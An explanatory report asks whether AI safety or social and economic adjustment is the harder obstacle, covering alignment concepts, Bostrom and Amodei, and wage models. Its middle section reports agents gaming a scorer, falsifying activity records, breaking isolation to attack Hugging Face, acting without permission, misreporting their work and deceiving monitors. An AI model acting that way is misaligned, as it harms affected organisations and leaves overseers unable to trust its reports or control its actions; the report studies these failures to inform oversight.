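# Is AI Safety the Main Obstacle to a Good Future with Advanced AI, or Is Social Adjustment Harder?

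## The claim and what "solving AI safety" can mean

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The harm might come from a system that pursues aims its makers never intended, or from a person who uses a capable system as a weapon. Researchers in the field worry most about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work. Other researchers consider what happens if AI safely does nearly all the work that people now do. Society would still have to decide who gets the income, who holds power, and how people spend their time. Some therefore claim that once AI is safe, the hardest problem left is social and psychological.

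As an argument, the claim has three steps:

1. Developers can make advanced AI safe.
2. Serious problems would remain after they had done so.
3. The hardest of these problems are social and psychological rather than technical. People would have to share income and power when nobody needs their labour, rebuild their institutions, and find purpose when their effort is optional.

People can reject the argument at any step. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to escape human control will think it fails at the start. Someone who expects safe AI to solve the other problems will say that nothing serious remains. Others may agree that plenty remains, but expect people to divide the money decently, take up hobbies, and then use their new powers to do something morally terrible.

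Even if all three steps are true, they only rank the problems that remain once AI safety is solved, so they don't show that social adjustment is harder than safety. The harder problem also isn't necessarily the main obstacle to a good future, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose there is a 30% chance that safety fails, and that this would destroy all of the future's value. Suppose also that if safety succeeds, there is a 60% chance that society adjusts badly, and that this would destroy a quarter of the value. Failure at adjustment, if safety succeeds, is then twice as likely as failure at safety. Yet the expected loss from bad adjustment is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 10.5% of the future's value, against 30% from unsafe AI. If bad adjustment destroyed nine tenths of the value instead, the expected loss from it would be 37.8%, and adjustment would be the bigger obstacle. How bad a social failure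 would be, and whether anyone could later undo it, matters as much as how likely it is.

### What "solved" could mean

Researchers use the word "alignment" for at least two properties, so people who argue about whether alignment is enough can easily mean different things by it. Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what the person or body directing it wants, whatever that is. An engineer can work on it without settling any question in moral philosophy. Strong alignment is much more demanding, because it requires the system to act on what people collectively value, or would value after good reflection.

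Companies have commercial reasons to aim for intent alignment, since customers pay for systems that do as they ask. Intent alignment is also easier to train for than a goal as broad as a just society. A trainer can judge whether a draft email is what the customer wanted, but nobody knows how to grade thousands of attempts at a just society.

Intent alignment may be a less sound idea than it looks, though, when the AI is much smarter than the person in charge. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly. He separates this from the more familiar worry about whether the AI would want to follow the instructions. An ant colony with a perfectly willing human servant might manage to ask for sugar, but it could not ask for most of what a human can do, because it has no idea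 that those things exist.

Obedience also creates a danger, since a system that does whatever anyone asks will help a terrorist too. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares such AI to a country of mercenaries. Misuse prevention covers anything that stops people from using such a system to cause a catastrophe, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who has access, and securing it against theft.

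Adaptation means the changes in institutions, laws, customs and personal expectations that let a society live well with advanced AI. It falls entirely outside safety.

Solving AI safety also depends on how widely a solution spreads, because a working method in one laboratory would not let the rest of the world move on to other worries. One company might have a method that keeps its models aligned up to a certain level of capability, while a rival trains past that level because customers will pay for the result. Or a company might release a model for anyone to download, and somebody might retrain it to drop its refusals. Getting rivals to accept a common method is partly a political job, so the safety problem involves some politics from the beginning.

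The most useful definition of "solving AI safety" is making AI systems reliably intent-aligned and having safeguards that prevent catastrophic misuse. This would be worth achieving, but it leaves open whether social adjustment is harder. The serious problems that AI may bring even then are post-alignment problems. More ambitious goals, such as strong alignment, need their own names because including them in the definition would change the answer to the report's question.

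### One company with an obedient AI

Suppose a company owns an AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer. The AI has no hidden aims and always does what the directors want, in the spirit they intend. They ask for a malaria vaccine and get one. Then they ask it to run their competitors out of business, find the tax arrangement that costs them least, and work out which argument will sway each member of a legislature. It does all of that too. The AI has not malfunctioned, and much of what the directors asked for is legal.

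So intent alignment leaves most political questions unresolved, including who should own the AI and who else has a claim on the income it brings in. It doesn't even settle whose intent counts. The chief executive and the board may want opposite things, or a government may claim the AI on grounds of national security.

Preventing misuse blocks the worst requests, such as one for a designed plague. How much else it blocks depends on where misuse ends and ordinary self-interest begins, and Amodei's own categories show how hard that line is to draw. He treats the seizure of power by a dictator or a rogue company as a security risk, and in the same part of the essay warns that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies. But he treats a small group's control of government policy through sheer wealth as an economic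 problem. The directors in the example could move from great wealth to effective rule in small steps, none of which a safety team would flag. If every one of those steps counts as misuse, "solving safety" includes a good deal of politics, and the list of remaining problems is shorter only because some of them have been reclassified as safety problems.

The directors could ask the AI to design a fair handover of control to a body with a better claim to it, such as a council of states that must agree unanimously on every use. The AI might do this very well, but the directors would first have to want the handover, and everyone else would have to trust a plan made by the company's own AI.

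If the AI is instead strongly aligned, the directors' wishes no longer decide anything. If people would on reflection object to a few shareholders taking all the income, the AI works to prevent that. It does the same if they would hate a life without purpose. Any other problem that people would want fixed after good reflection, a capable enough AI fixes as far as physics allows. If they would not want it fixed, it does not count as a problem by this standard. The remaining problems therefore disappear, but only because of how strong alignment is defined.

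This matters for a common prediction in writing on superintelligence, that an aligned one would almost guarantee a utopia. The prediction is plausible if humanity has already solved every part of the problem of aiming the machine at what people would ideally want, but it is then close to a tautology, because the machine is already assumed to produce good outcomes. It still has some content, since it implies that a lack of intelligence is most of what keeps people from a far better world. But it offers no reassurance about the company with the obedient AI.

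Somebody also has to do the reflecting. The research organisation Forethought sketches a condition it calls viatopia, which society could aim for after superintelligence without committing everyone to one narrow ideal. Its provisional features include collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, decision-making that helps people realise what they value, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Building such institutions is a form of social adaptation, so people have to make real progress on the social problem before they can claim to have solved safety in the sense of strong alignment.

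### From Keynes to Amodei

The worry is older than AI. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" that growth would nearly end the struggle for subsistence within a hundred years. Mankind would then face its lasting problem of how to use its leisure. Keynes reached this conclusion by assuming that scarcity would be solved, and later writers have made similar assumptions about whatever problem they considered pressing in their own day.

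The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was about what might happen if AI development goes wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that the development of superintelligence goes right and that human labour becomes obsolete. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to the book's own description, the challenge in such a world is "not technological but philosophical and spiritual".

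That sounds much like the third step of the claim, but Bostrom assumes that people develop superintelligence "safely and ethically" and then use its powers well. Because he takes up purpose only after assuming that the politics went well, his argument doesn't show that purpose is a harder problem than politics. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts the book with older utopian writing, in which scarcity persists and a government shares things out fairly, and remarks that Bostrom barely touches on politics. The reviewer suspects that politics would survive even in the world Bostrom describes. Suppose people may climb Everest in a zone where no technology will rescue them, because they want the danger to be real. A climber falls into a crevasse and, dying, shouts that he has changed his mind. Even with abundance, someone would have to decide beforehand whether climbers are allowed to do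 that.

Amodei's essay comes closest to the full sequence, with safety first, then the economy, then the human condition. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. The adviser would first ask whether this "country of geniuses" is hostile. If it just follows instructions, terrorists might use it. A dictator or company that built and controls it might use it to dominate everyone else. Even if it poses no security threat and only takes part in the world economy, it could cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth. If none of that happens, the pace of change could still be destabilising in ways that are hard to foresee.

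Amodei begins his discussion of the economy by setting security risks aside, or assuming that people have solved them, and he begins the last part by supposing that society has dealt with everything before it. This order is sensible for an essay, but it doesn't rank the problems by difficulty. Human purpose is the last of his three examples of indirect effects, after rapid advances in biology and unhealthy changes in how people live. He is fairly relaxed about it. He thinks that finding purpose is a matter of attitude, that it never depended on being the best in the world at something, and that people need to break the link between economic value and self-worth. He allows that society might still handle the change badly. He hopes that trustworthy AI will help to anticipate and prevent problems from all these indirect effects, but says this isn't guaranteed.

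Amodei gives the example of an AI that watches a person's every move and tells them exactly what to do and say. The person might live well by following it, but would have no freedom and nothing to be proud of. An intent-aligned system would provide this service to anyone who asked. Part of his answer is to improve the constitution that Anthropic writes for its Claude models, so that they serve their users' long-term interests in a way thoughtful people would endorse. He says this goes beyond what is needed to prevent the autonomy risks at the top of his list. It is a step from intent alignment towards strong alignment, at least for the individual user. So he still assigns developers some of what looks like adaptation.

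He also doesn't expect the problems to come one at a time. Job losses and concentrated wealth may force people to face the other dangers amid public anger, perhaps even civil unrest. If he is right, "once AI is safe" is slightly misleading, because adaptation could go wrong early enough to undermine the safety work.

### Rival answers

Neither Bostrom nor Amodei endorses the whole claim, and people disagree about what is hardest once AI is safe.

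One answer is that people with no labour to sell could end up poor, or could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Researchers call this loss of influence gradual disempowerment. Amodei comes closest to this answer. He turns to the economy as soon as he has set security aside, and he thinks a problem of that size will need government intervention, but he doesn't say that it is harder than keeping AI under control.

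Another is purpose, since people may struggle to find a point to their lives when nothing depends on their effort. Bostrom writes about this problem, assuming that safety, ethics and good use are already in place.

A third answer is moral error. A safe, rich and contented civilisation could still be badly mistaken about right and wrong, and so lose most of what the future might have been worth. The philosopher William MacAskill holds this view in *Better Futures* (2025), a series that includes the essay "No Easy Eutopia". Forethought points to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on factory farms every year, whose suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. This answer weakens the claim more than the others do, because moral error doesn't fit the description "social and psychological" very well. A society could adapt well, with fair incomes and busy,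 cheerful citizens, and still treat animals this way without anyone feeling that a problem remained.

Another argument is that people could cope with all of these changes over a century but not over a decade. Amodei takes this seriously, saying that fast change would make the transition unusually painful, though it doesn't rule out an eventual recovery of employment. Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) partly supports the claim. He calls the way civilisation co-evolves with science and technology the central problem of the century, and he includes climate change and genetic engineering as well as superintelligence. But he counts the supply of safety as part of that problem, whereas the claim treats it as something people finish first.

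## Whether safety is close to solved

Early in 2026, some safety researchers thought developers were most of the way to making advanced AI safe. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Amodei is less optimistic and has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

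Someone could reach opposite answers about the main obstacle depending on whether they trusted Dalrymple or Amodei about safety. Suppose again that a society with safe AI has a 60% chance of adjusting badly, and that this would destroy a quarter of the future's value. If safety has a 6% chance of failing and destroying everything, the expected loss from unsafe AI is 6% of the future's value, and the expected loss from bad adjustment is 0.94 × 0.6 × 0.25, or about 14%. If safety has a 25% chance of failing, the expected loss is 25% from unsafe AI and about 11% from bad adjustment. The two losses are equal when safety has roughly a 13% chance of failing. The social figures are only illustrations, and "really, really badly" is vaguer than extinction.

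Safety also gets special weight because some failures would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's future. A country can change a bad tax system after the next election, but extinction can't be reversed. Safety failures aren't the only irreversible ones, though. Gradual disempowerment would also be permanent if people had no realistic way to take decisions back from obedient AI systems.

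The other reason for worry is that nobody has tried the current methods on systems well beyond human ability. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Much of today's training depends on someone judging how well the AI did. If the work is too hard for the judge to follow, training may reward answers that merely look good. Researchers hope to extend human judgement by having weaker, trusted models watch stronger ones, but Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects a lot to break down once models are far beyond people.

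AI work may not stay easy to supervise for long. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises a November report by the news site Axios, a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased Claude model. If the proof holds up, people in at least one field are already supervising work that hardly anyone could have produced.

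### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, on cybersecurity problems. Some of the problems were unintentionally impossible to solve. OpenAI let METR, an outside research organisation, into its offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

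The agents seem mainly to have sought information about the automated scorer to get passing marks on tasks they couldn't do. Many joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assignment. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own activity, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

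*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. The incident is strong evidence that agents can knowingly exceed their instructions, work together in large numbers, and go unnoticed for days. It is much weaker evidence of extinction risk. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own argument, and nothing in the incident shows that the agents could have resisted a determined effort to stop them or that the damage was beyond repair.

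In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* explains that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

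This is partly good news, since internal testing caught the problem and OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference. But it also shows that a more capable model can be less well aligned than its predecessor, so developers can't count on each new version to be safer. The company had paused training of its most capable models only the week before. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

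Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had safety problems. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported in August that a British safety evaluation had found agents running on the two companies' models taking unauthorised actions online. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. By late September, the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). A count alone doesn't distinguish harmless slips from break-ins, so it can't show how serious the incidents were.

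In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI's guess that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads). OpenAI says it's uncertain about this. If the guess is right, training meant to address one safety problem caused another.

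A few days later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's summary, they worried that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach models to game the tests and get around guardrails. They also worried that the most advanced internal systems gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some thought developers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Anonymous employees' claims are hard to check, and frightened employees may be more likely to contact a journalist, but these sources have access to models that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that keeping those models inside the company doesn't fully solve the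 problem, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

### Why some researchers are still hopeful

Some of the optimists' good reasons still held after the events of 2026. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. Language models then gained a working understanding of notions like "helpful" and "harmful" from training on huge quantities of human writing. That removed one of the old obstacles, though the Hugging Face agents showed that understanding a value doesn't guarantee acting on it.

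Garriga-Alonso mainly argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He thinks progress is smooth and expensive enough that no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. Researchers also build "model organisms", which are models that misbehave in known ways, to test remedies where they can measure success. On this view, the Hugging Face attack was a failure that developers could recover from and learn from. OpenAI found out what happened, invited outsiders in, and installed a new system to catch misbehaviour sooner.

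In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that Anthropic's automated researchers, AI systems that do research themselves, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This is encouraging because safety work could then speed up along with everything else. But somebody had already picked out those failures. The result doesn't show whether such systems would find a failure that nobody had thought of, or repair a much more capable model that was hiding one. Mitigating a failure can also mean making it rarer without eliminating it.

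In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's testing and risks, Anthropic rates the model's misalignment risk as "low". This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it applies only to that model. Both the rating and the fears of the employees who spoke to Axios can be correct, because the employees were talking about more powerful models that the public hasn't seen.

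Learning from failure takes time, and developers may soon have less of it between model generations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's in-house AI research and development completed by its AI systems with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. So the optimists need failures to remain recoverable while models become much more capable and help build their successors. That might happen, but the evidence so far comes from models that people can still mostly supervise, so the first step of the claim is possible but far from established.

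### Großmann's three claims

Some people think we shouldn't expect safety ever to be finished. Großmann (2026) argues this in detail in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He claims that the target of alignment is ill-defined, that nobody can give general guarantees of hitting even a well-defined target, and that a system made of aligned parts may still be unsafe.

Großmann argues that the target of alignment is ill-defined because people's values differ, conflict and change. AI itself may change them. People who work alongside AI agents for years may come to accept more independent behaviour from them, including behaviour they would once have considered misaligned. Judging an AI by its results doesn't solve the problem. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, everyone would probably have been delighted. If transformers later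 did severe harm, it would be odd to conclude that the AI had been misaligned all along. Großmann thinks people should set the target in advance, much as a court judges negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

This is a serious problem for strong alignment. It matters less for intent alignment, since an agent taking a test clearly shouldn't break into another company. But ordinary tasks still leave some things vague. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it runs into obstacles. A user who asks an agent to book a trip hasn't said how many times it may try before checking with them. Someone has to set that limit, and different customers would want different limits.

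Großmann's claim about guarantees relies on results from computer science. Some questions about programs are undecidable, which means no procedure can answer them correctly in every case. Others are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all possible inputs is NP-hard for simple neural networks and undecidable for more general systems. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations can't generally certify such a property when the possible inputs are unlimited. Monitoring the system as it runs doesn't solve this problem either. Großmann also cites Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

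These results are about the worst case, so they don't put practical safety out of reach. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running, but programmers still write programs that stop, by keeping them simple enough to check, testing them, and restarting the ones that hang. Großmann accepts that his worst-case results leave room for success with restricted systems and narrow objectives. The results count against the possibility of a general procedure that certifies an AI as aligned wherever anyone might use it.

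However, there are two reasons to take the worst case more seriously with AI than with ordinary software. First, people who want to misuse a model will look for prompts that defeat its filters, so a rare weakness won't stay rare in practice. Second, tests may mislead because a model may behave better when it is being tested. Großmann reports an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful prompts more often in those tests.

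A natural reply is that society doesn't need a proof, only AI that is reliable enough for the job and other safeguards for when it fails. Großmann agrees that many uses don't need perfection, but he argues that small failure rates add up. If an agent goes seriously wrong once in a million tasks, and people give it a hundred million tasks a day, there will be about a hundred serious failures a day. If a separate monitor catches 99% of them, one a day still gets through. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. One ruined spreadsheet a day would be well worth accepting, but a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an irreversible catastrophe comes to about 1% over a century.

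The calculation also assumes that failures are independent of each other and of the monitor. They weren't at Hugging Face, where about 700 agents joined the same attack and agents were researching how to falsify the records a monitor would read. Sufficient reliability is still a reasonable goal, and worst-case theorems don't rule it out, but developers can't establish it by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, and have to show that one failure won't lead to the others.

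Großmann describes a study in which Shen and colleagues compared single AI systems with organisations of several agents, all built from models that Anthropic trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but worse on ethical criteria. He admits that no study of this sort shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that safety training on individual models doesn't reliably carry over to groups of them.

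Großmann's examples make the stronger claim more plausible. A small hacking group might give up when it meets unfamiliar software. An AI could explain the software's architecture, interpret some logs and adapt some code, all of which are acceptable tasks to help with, and the group could then carry out the attack. Another example is public bodies that invite comments on their plans. Few people used to write hundreds of comments because it took so much work. If AI makes it almost no work, a public body could be unable to cope even if every system does exactly what its user wants. No change to any one model would obviously fix this, because the public body needs a new way of taking comments. This example supports the second step of the original claim, that serious problems would remain after developers had aligned their systems.

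### Safety as upkeep

If Großmann is right, safety work will never be finished. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes a similar case by comparing alignment to marriage and geopolitics, which people have to keep renegotiating. A good reply from a commenter on that essay is that an automated system that was generally competent at managing and negotiating these things would be a solution in every sense that matters.

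A task can also be permanent without being especially hard. Cities will always have to treat their drinking water, but in a city that does this well, hardly anyone would name cholera as the main obstacle to a good life. So even if safety always needs attention, social adjustment could still turn out harder. That depends on whether safety becomes routine upkeep or remains a series of emergencies, and in 2026 it looked much more like a series of emergencies.

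Water stays clean partly because inspectors take samples and companies have to report contamination. AI has less outside oversight of this kind than one might expect. Konstantinos Voudouris, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that people can delegate to each other tolerably safely because of social norms and institutions, which don't yet constrain AI agents. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, they add that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment, from choosing the training data to overseeing the finished system. Human supervisors are biased, disagree about values, run out of attention, and can't always check expert work. A better training method won't help much if the people whose judgements it uses are exhausted or don't understand what they are judging.

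The Hugging Face investigation shows why outside investigators matter and how little power they have. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR praised its openness. But OpenAI set the scope, which left out earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and it could remove any non-public information from the published account. METR took no payment, and it reports that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the text notes. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

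Investigators who need an invitation have a reason to be tactful, and better research can't remove that problem. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, one reader contrasts these terms with the access given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader suggests that the law should force companies to admit investigators after sufficiently severe incidents.

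METR has since called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Without one, the public has to take the developer's word that it has fixed the cause. The optimists' hope of learning from failure also depends on finding the cause.

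Reporting has improved a little. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported that OpenAI published six incidents in September, its first under a new disclosure framework. Voluntary disclosure is useful, but it works badly when it is most needed, because the company with the most embarrassing incident has the most reason to keep quiet. A regulator can require every company to report the same kinds of incident, and can share the lessons so that rivals don't repeat the mistake.

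Regulators also matter because safety costs money. OpenAI gave up a product launch over GPT-6.1 Astra, and a less careful competitor could have taken the customers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, since their systems would need to be "millions of times safer" to match the level of safety people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki are among 22 experts who asked policymakers to put auditors inside AI companies and set concrete safety requirements.

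A law giving investigators a right of entry is a safety measure because it helps prevent serious harm from AI. It also changes institutions, so it counts as adaptation too. The same is true of auditors and compulsory incident reports, so the line between safety and adaptation is partly artificial. They still differ, because a country can set up an excellent AI inspectorate without deciding who should get the income from automated work or helping people who have lost their sense of purpose. But if a legislature takes ten years to create the inspectorate and the models become dangerous in five, slow social adjustment will have caused a safety failure.

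## Income and political power without human labour

Even if developers solve AI safety, a bookkeeper could lose most of her income because obedient AI does her job well and cheaply. If this happened to most people, and they no longer had the power to change it, they could be much worse off even though the world was far richer.

### The ceiling on wages

Buyers have no reason to pay a person more for an hour's work than it would cost to have AI do the same work, plus any extra they will pay to have a person do it. If AI does that work for $2 and customers will pay $5 extra for a person, the wage can't stay above $7 an hour, because customers would switch to AI. It may be lower, because workers compete with each other.

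The premium p is close to zero for bookkeeping, since few people care who does it. It's much higher for a priest or a wedding singer, but it falls as more people offer the same service. The bookkeepers, drivers and lawyers who lose their jobs can't all become wedding singers at today's rates, because the number of weddings is limited.

In a hypothetical town, 100 workers produce $3,000 worth of goods and services an hour. They earn $20 each, or $2,000 in total, and the other $1,000 goes to the owners of the land, buildings and machines. Then AI becomes able to do every job in town. Firms use it to raise output to $9,000 an hour, and running it costs $600 an hour. All 100 workers find new jobs where customers want a person. Each produces $7 of output an hour and is paid all of it, which adds $700 to the town's output. A dollar buys the same amount throughout. Wages have fallen by 65%, even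 though total output has more than tripled and everyone has a job.

This town has plenty of everything. If the workers equally split what is left after paying for the AI, each would get $91 an hour, more than four times the old wage. The problem is distribution, and making the AI more obedient wouldn't fix it.

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, derives a similar ceiling from a formal model. In the model, people have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, or "compute". Workers still have some economic value because each of them saves the compute that would otherwise be needed to do their job. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes α units of compute, and one more unit of compute would add A to the economy's output, then the long-run wage is at most A × α, which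 is k. This is higher than the electricity bill for the chips because it includes what they could have earned doing other work.

Restrepo's model has no separate p. He suggests that enough compute could make up for any lack of human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI that matched the world's best therapists and knew its patient perfectly. Where people do care about the human touch, he represents this as a higher α. This makes p look less safe than in the town, since competition from a good enough AI might eliminate it.

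The ceiling stays fixed while the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ operations a second each, the top of his range for a human brain, all the brains on Earth would together perform fewer than 10²⁸. He also thinks that people may never automate much of today's work, such as hospitality or live performance, because the economy can keep growing without more of it. In his model, though, such work stays with people because it pays too little to justify using compute on it.

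### When wages would actually fall

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI, which seems to contradict the town example. If some workers set up a zone without AGI and carried on exactly as before, they would produce what they used to produce. A competitive market would already have moved them there if they could earn more that way, so wages in the AGI economy can't be lower than the old ones.

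Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier result. In their model, human work consists of many small tasks of differing complexity, and AI automates the simple ones first. Automation pushes wages down by leaving people with fewer tasks that only they can do. It also encourages investment in machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages depend on which of these happens faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

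| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover from around year 9 |

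After the collapse in the baseline scenario, the economy grows by 18% a year. Output is then A(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, so one more worker adds as much output as one more machine, and a worker's wage is no higher than the return on a machine.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse equals what a worker would produce without machines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute and assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so his workers start with no machines to lose. Real workers' wages depend partly on buildings, lorries and land that somebody else owns, and people in the AGI-free zone would have to compete with AI companies to rent them.

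Restrepo admits that his argument fails if production needs other finite resources. He expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of resources such as energy, and because wages and returns to land combined would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor", he writes. But a tenant who owns no land doesn't benefit from a higher total if her wage falls while rents rise. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years and then decline, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

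The ceiling is fairly secure, but whether most wages would fall below today's level depends on how fast automation goes, how well investment keeps up, who owns the things that stay scarce, and p. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people, wages can keep growing even when AI could do everything.

### Comparisons with earlier machines

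People have worried before that machines would take their jobs, and it has mostly turned out well. Amodei explains why with the example of farming. Even when machines did 90% of the work, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so each hour of their labour became more valuable. Eventually machines did nearly all of the work, and people moved to factories and later to offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do now.

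Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against workers adapting to AI as they did to earlier machines, for four reasons. First, AI improves faster than workers can retrain. Second, it is unusually broad. If a machine could only do a junior banker's job, the banker could move into consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but AI may take the entry-level work in all three fields at once. It would probably be good at any new jobs that appeared, too. Third, AI seems to be moving from lower to higher levels of ability, as it did in going from mediocre to very strong programming, so it might shut people of lower intellectual ability out of many occupations at once, and retraining can't do much about that. Fourth, earlier machines had gaps that people could fill. AI has gaps too, but developers find them and train the next model to close them, often within months.

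The breadth of AI is the most important of these. A fast machine with narrow abilities would still leave people with somewhere to go.

The usual objection from economics is comparative advantage. Suppose AI is a thousand times better than people at research and ten times better at gardening. Every hour AI spent gardening would mean much less research, so people should do the gardening even though they are worse at both. Amodei replies that this argument starts to weaken when AI is thousands of times more productive. Even small transaction costs might make it not worthwhile to trade with people, and their wages might be very low anyway.

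Restrepo's better reply is that the AI in the gardening example leaves the gardening to a human because its own time is scarce. As compute grows, it makes sense to use some for gardening as well as research, and the cost of an AI gardener then sets a human gardener's wage. Comparative advantage means people can still sell their work, but the wage may be too low to live on.

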